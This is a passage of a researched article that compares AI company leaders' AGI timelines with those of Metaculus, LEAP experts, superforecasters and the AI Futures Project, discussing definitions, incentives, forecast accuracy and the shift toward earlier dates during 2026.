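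Five years from November 2023 is November 2028. At the nearest Metaculus readings, that was 2.9 years before the median for the strong question and 2.9 years after the median for the weak one. His definition falls between the two questions because it covers far more exams than the weak question but leaves out the strong question's model car. Leading models already pass the strong question's knowledge test, so this forecast may well come true early.

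In March 2026 Huang said on Lex Fridman's podcast, "I think we've achieved AGI." Headlines usually left out the definition Fridman had given him, which was an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang thought a company could qualify even if it was worth that much only briefly, perhaps because of a simple app that went viral. He said there was no chance that a hundred thousand such agents could build Nvidia. He was therefore agreeing that AI might get lucky once in a business where many people try, whereas the charter's definition requires reliably better work across most of the economy.

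He made a similar claim on Nvidia's earnings call on 26 August 2026, the day TIME published Altman's forecast. Asked about the race to AGI at companies such as OpenAI, he saw little point in arguing about it, according to 新智元, since the industry hadn't agreed on what intelligence was, let alone how to measure AGI. But he added that "for many tasks" one could say AGI had been achieved. The article's subheading omits those three words, which matter because a system that matches people only at many tasks isn't general in the sense of either Metaculus question.

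Huang's evidence was a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that drops an AI agent into unfamiliar video games without telling it the rules or the goal. Nvidia had used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% without help. Without changing the model, Nvidia added a lasting memory and a second program that steered the agent away from dead ends. François Chollet, who created the test, objected within hours that Nvidia had solved only the public demonstration games, which is not the same as passing the benchmark. Even a valid score would be weak evidence of AGI. In January 2025 Altman was citing OpenAI's 87.5% on an earlier version of the test, where 85% counted as a pass, but models again struggled with the next versions.

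Neither of his 2026 statements is a forecast, so the gaps in the table below show only how far apart the definitions are.

### Hassabis's harder test

Hassabis has usually given a range. In May 2023 he told a Wall Street Journal festival that AGI could be a few years away, maybe within a decade. Early in 2025 he said it was "probably like 3-5 years away", and in March 2025 he told reporters in London that the abilities that make up AGI would begin to emerge over the next five to ten years. The two 2025 ranges barely overlap. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026 he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade.

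The last of these is the easiest to compare with the Metaculus median, which also marks a 50% chance. None of the other four executives stated a probability as plainly in their main forecasts.

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. In the 2025 remark that Taylor quotes, he suggested testing whether the system can invent its own scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. It should come up with "a new Riemann hypothesis", or arrive at relativity from the information Einstein had. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis met Musk's test for superintelligence, but it doesn't meet this standard, because Bernhard Riemann had supplied the conjecture.

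Hassabis has also said that the models of 2025 and early 2026 didn't keep learning after training, planned poorly over long periods, and could solve very hard problems while failing at easy ones. He thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. In December 2026, Altman described the models of the time as already "obviously capable of net new discovery". The two views may be compatible, because a new chip design or a better piece of code is also a discovery, though a much smaller one than relativity.

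| Statement | Date implied | Strong median (gap in years) | Weak median (gap in years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, November 2023 | November 2028 at the latest | October 2031 (2.9) | January 2026 (−2.9) |
| Huang, March 2026 | already here | September 2032 (6.5) | June 2028 (2.3) |
| Huang, August 2026 | already here "for many tasks" | November 2030 (4.2) | September 2027 (1.0) |
| Hassabis, May 2023 | May 2033 at the latest | October 2031 (−1.6) | January 2026 (−7.3) |
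| Hassabis, early 2025 | early 2028 to early 2030 | July 2031 (1.5 to 3.5) | December 2026 (−3.1 to −1.1) |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | March 2030 to March 2035 | April 2030 (−5.0 to 0.1) | December 2026 (−8.3 to −3.3) |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | end of 2030 | November 2033 (2.9) | October 2027 (−3.2) |

### Was Hassabis closest to the forecasters?

Hassabis's forecasts were usually, but not always, closer to Metaculus's strong median than those of the other executives. In January 2026 his date was 2.9 years before the median, while Altman's date for an automated researcher and Amodei's for powerful AI were both more than five and a half years before it. In 2023, however, Hassabis and Altman had the same outer limit, and in March 2025 Altman was closer. His date of January 2029 was 1.2 years before the median, while the middle of Hassabis's five-to-ten-year range, autumn 2032, was about two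 and a half years after it.

Hassabis's central date has long been near 2030. In early 2024 he recalled that DeepMind's founders had planned in 2010 for a twenty-year project, and said it was on track. During 2026 the Metaculus forecasters brought their strong median forward by over three and a half years, to April 2030. If Hassabis still expects AGI by the end of 2030, his date was almost three years earlier than theirs before that change and is now eight months later.

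Hassabis and the Metaculus forecasters probably agree less than their similar dates suggest. A machine could assemble the model car, pass the exams and pass a two-hour Turing test without being able to discover relativity. If Metaculus asked about Hassabis's version of AGI, its forecasters would probably give a later date than they do for the strong question, and he would again be more optimistic than they are.

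## What commentators have concluded from the gap

Commentators who distrust the executives' dates say that company heads profit from early forecasts, or that they keep pushing the dates back. Others attribute the gap to different definitions of AGI, or to the use of Metaculus as the benchmark. Several of these explanations can be partly true at once.

### Incentives and inside knowledge

AI companies have to raise enormous sums and compete for scarce researchers, and both are easier if people believe AGI is near. 80,000 Hours accepts in its review of five groups of forecasters that company leaders are unusually optimistic about AI and want to promote their work and attract funding. Harsher critics compare these leaders to tobacco executives vouching for tobacco's safety, and give their dates almost no weight.

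80,000 Hours counts company leaders, who see the next generation of models before anyone else, "among the most right" about recent progress, though too optimistic. It expects AI to progress more slowly than they say, but maybe only by a few years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also gives a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expect AI to automate their work soon. If nobody at the companies thought this possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some of them do is some evidence for it.

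The incentive explanation fits one difference among the executives. Hassabis, whose laboratory belongs to Google and doesn't depend on outside investors, has usually named later dates than Altman, Amodei and Musk, who raise outside money, but he is only one case.

A survey of experts found little sign of the same bias among employees. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts from computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, and found that the groups rarely differed significantly. If a stake in the industry were enough to make people expect faster progress, the industry group should have predicted faster progress than the others. But only 20 of its 76 members worked for one of five leading AI companies, and none was answering the survey to impress investors, so incentives could still affect what company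 heads say in public.

### Dates that recede

Critics also complain that executives keep predicting AGI the same number of years away. They point out that Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year off, and that Amodei gave a timeline of two to three years in 2023 and roughly the same one in early 2025. Amodei's defenders answer that he was forecasting two different things. In 2023 he meant a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, which is far less capable than the "country of geniuses" he forecast in 2025.

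The table applies the same test to everyone by giving the horizon of each forecast in years.

| Forecast | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 1.7 (April 2024) | under 2 | 1.3 (August) |
| Amodei | 2 to 3 (2023) | up to 2.9 (January) | no new date |
| Altman | – | up to 4.0 (January) | 0.3 (August) |
| Hassabis | up to 10 (May 2023) | 5 to 10 (March) | 4.9 (January) |
| Metaculus, weak question | 2.5 (July 2023) | 1.9 (January), 2.0 (October) | 2.0 (June), about 1 (latest) |
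| Metaculus, strong question | 8.2 (July 2023) | 5.1 (February), 7.6 (October) | 3.4 (December) |

The complaint that AGI dates keep receding fits Musk's forecasts but not Altman's, whose horizon shrank by almost four years in the nineteen months between his two forecasts. From January 2025 to June 2026, the Metaculus forecasters, who have no money at stake, kept weak AGI about two years away, so a receding date isn't proof of hype.

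A forecaster can keep moving their median back and still be consistent. If they always see a 29% chance that an event will happen within the next twelve months, their median will always be two years away, because the chance that it still hasn't happened after two years is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%. The chance that it still hasn't happened after three years is 36%, so three years of moving the median back would not show that the forecaster had been wrong. This defence works for people who give probabilities, but not for Musk, who said in 2025 that superintelligence would come by the following year "for sure".

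### How much of the gap is definition

The two Metaculus questions give a rough measure of how much definitions matter, since both medians come from the same site. In October 2025 the median for the strong AGI question was about 5.6 years later than the median for the weak one. That difference was about as large as the gaps between the forecasters' date and Altman's date for an automated researcher (5.2 years) or Amodei's Davos forecast (5.4 years). Changing the question could therefore move the forecasters' date by as much as the entire gap.

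Wording has an even larger effect in other surveys. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for AI that could automate every occupation. 80,000 Hours finds this difference hard to explain, because occupations are just sets of tasks.

A looser definition of AGI explains most of the gap between Huang's date and the Metaculus forecast, and much of the gap for Altman's forecast of an internal AGI by the end of 2026. It doesn't explain the gaps for Amodei or Musk, who both set a higher intellectual bar than Metaculus does. A Metaculus question that matched their definitions might get a later median and widen their gaps, unless the strong question's median is late mainly because the AI must also assemble a model car.

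Definitions also explain less of the gap than they used to. The two medians were about 4.6 years apart in June 2026 and 3.2 at the next reading. Forecasters now seem to expect less time between a system that passes the easier tests and one that can also build the car.

### Is Metaculus a fair yardstick?

80,000 Hours objects to the robotics task, but it also considers the strong question too lax because it doesn't test whether a system can carry out long projects or come up with new scientific ideas. A system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI, which may make them expect AGI sooner.

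The groups in the review give widely different forecasts, even when they use the same definition. The table adds the latest figure from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced Murphy and colleagues' survey.

| Group | When asked | 25% chance by | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | unclear |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 | strong question |
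| Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters | 2023 | about 2029 | strong question |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 | better than people at all tasks |
| Other superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | strong question |
| LEAP experts | spring 2026 | 2039, if AGI comes before 2100 | non-physical work |

The two groups of superforecasters, people who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, gave dates 18 years apart. Samotsvety's members had studied AI much more closely, which supports the selection argument, but they also answered after ChatGPT's release. People who follow a subject closely may also simply know more about it.

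The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a survey designed to avoid relying on enthusiasts. The institute chose 339 experts whom policymakers might consult, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists and staff of AI companies. It surveys them monthly, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues contrasted the panel's views with those of company leaders, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. Most of the panel rejected such early dates.

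The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel forecast AGI directly in spring 2026. To qualify as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work. For the forecast, AGI would count as having arrived once more than half of the panel agreed that such a system existed.

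The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median on the same condition was 2047. The experts' 2050 date excludes the remaining 20% chance that it happens later or never. Including that chance would move their even-odds date to roughly 2057.

Even the conditional date of 2050 was 17 years later than the median on Metaculus's strong AGI question as of June 2026, though LEAP's definition doesn't involve robotics. Metaculus forecasters were much closer to the executives than to this panel. Part of the difference arises because LEAP requires top-level performance in every desk occupation at a limited cost, which goes well beyond the exams and conversation that Metaculus requires. The rest may be due to differences between the two groups of forecasters.

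LEAP's well-known 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, which Gizmodo set against the company leaders' claims, is weaker evidence than it looks. The figure came from a question about what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. Critics objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who sees a 51% chance of unmistakably rapid progress could reasonably answer 51%, or 100% because everyone would agree if it happened. They also objected that the "slow" scenario already included household robots that make coffee and AI that handles half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute kept the question but changed its report to describe the 23% as an expected share of panelists.

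### Who has been more accurate so far?

No one can score the AGI forecasts yet, but shorter-term questions give some idea of each side's errors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted developments in 2025. Half of the respondents expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030.

The forecasters' median predictions for test scores were mostly good. They expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were somewhat too optimistic about a programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). Their biggest error was underestimating the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion rather than the $16 billion they expected.

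That error weakens some sceptics' argument that OpenAI's projection of roughly $100–120 billion in revenue for 2029 was far too modest for a company that expected AGI by then. If even enthusiasts underestimated one year's revenue growth by so much, a cautious projection four years ahead is poor evidence of what a company's leaders believe.

Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better on one-year questions than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. A good record on such questions therefore doesn't show whose AGI date to trust.

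Experts have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier study in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three standard AI tests. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, experts predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

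Forecasters' largest miss may be in mathematics. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. The median for 2030 was 20.4%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

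On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and independent mathematicians checked it with several proof-checking programs within a day (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked on it with Claude, wrote that he had set the direction but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

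The LEAP question is still formally open because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, at least two years after publication. The institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, so this rule makes low odds for 2030 easier to defend, but it can't explain the low odds for 2040.

Metaculus forecasters also expected a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis far too late. Days before the proof, their median date was 2035, according to Häggström (2026) in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Mowshowitz warns that many Metaculus users rarely revise their forecasts, so an up-to-date median would probably have been somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. In this case, Metaculus users did not expect too much of AI, as their interest in it might have led them to do.

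The closest forecast came from an executive, Hassabis, who said at the beginning of 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, which pointed to mid-2026. Press reports later took the problem to be Navier–Stokes. His date was about two months early, and a different company solved the problem. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute, made Hassabis's remark the biggest factor in his own forecast and gave a 40% probability for 2030, twice the panel's figure.

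The executives' other settled forecasts look worse. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had graded five well-known predictions and counted four as missed. Musk, Amodei and Altman made three of the four. Altman's was that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions, picked because they were prominent, are too few for a reliable score. Still, these executives expected too much too soon, while outside forecasters more often erred in the other direction.

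### The convergence of 2026

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, much as Metaculus did. Its main milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In December 2025 its new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had. Most of that change came from better modelling of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated, and a smaller part came from new evidence.

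Three months later, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New evidence mattered more this time. They now thought the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to four and a half months, instead of every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the task length required for full automation from three years to one. His new date was only a few months after Altman's March 2028 target for an automated researcher, though a researcher is harder to automate than a programmer.

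Some commentators think even these dates are too late. Häggström argues that mathematics has much in common with AI research, and that AI may be able to drive its own improvement within months. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything that can be definitely tested, including making better AI. According to Häggström, Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, granted the objection that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than people had thought, but answered that more efficient AI methods might also turn out to be easier than expected.

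Metaculus forecasters reacted much less. Between the last reading before the proof and 6 December, their median date for strong AGI moved earlier by less than seven months. They may be slow to revise their forecasts, as they were about the hypothesis itself. Or they may think that a proof, which a computer can check line by line, is little evidence of AI's ability to assemble a model car or pass a two-hour Turing test.

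The convergence would be stronger evidence for the executives' dates if the two sides had worked independently. Mayland relied heavily on Hassabis's statements, and the AI Futures Project gave some weight to company researchers. Metaculus users also read the executives' interviews, so part of the shift in their forecasts may reflect the executives' own opinions.

Some of the remaining gap may come from different assumptions about outside events rather than about how fast the technology can advance. Metaculus forecasters have to allow for war, regulation or a collapse in funding, while the AI Futures Project now states that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Executives rarely say whether their dates allow for such events.
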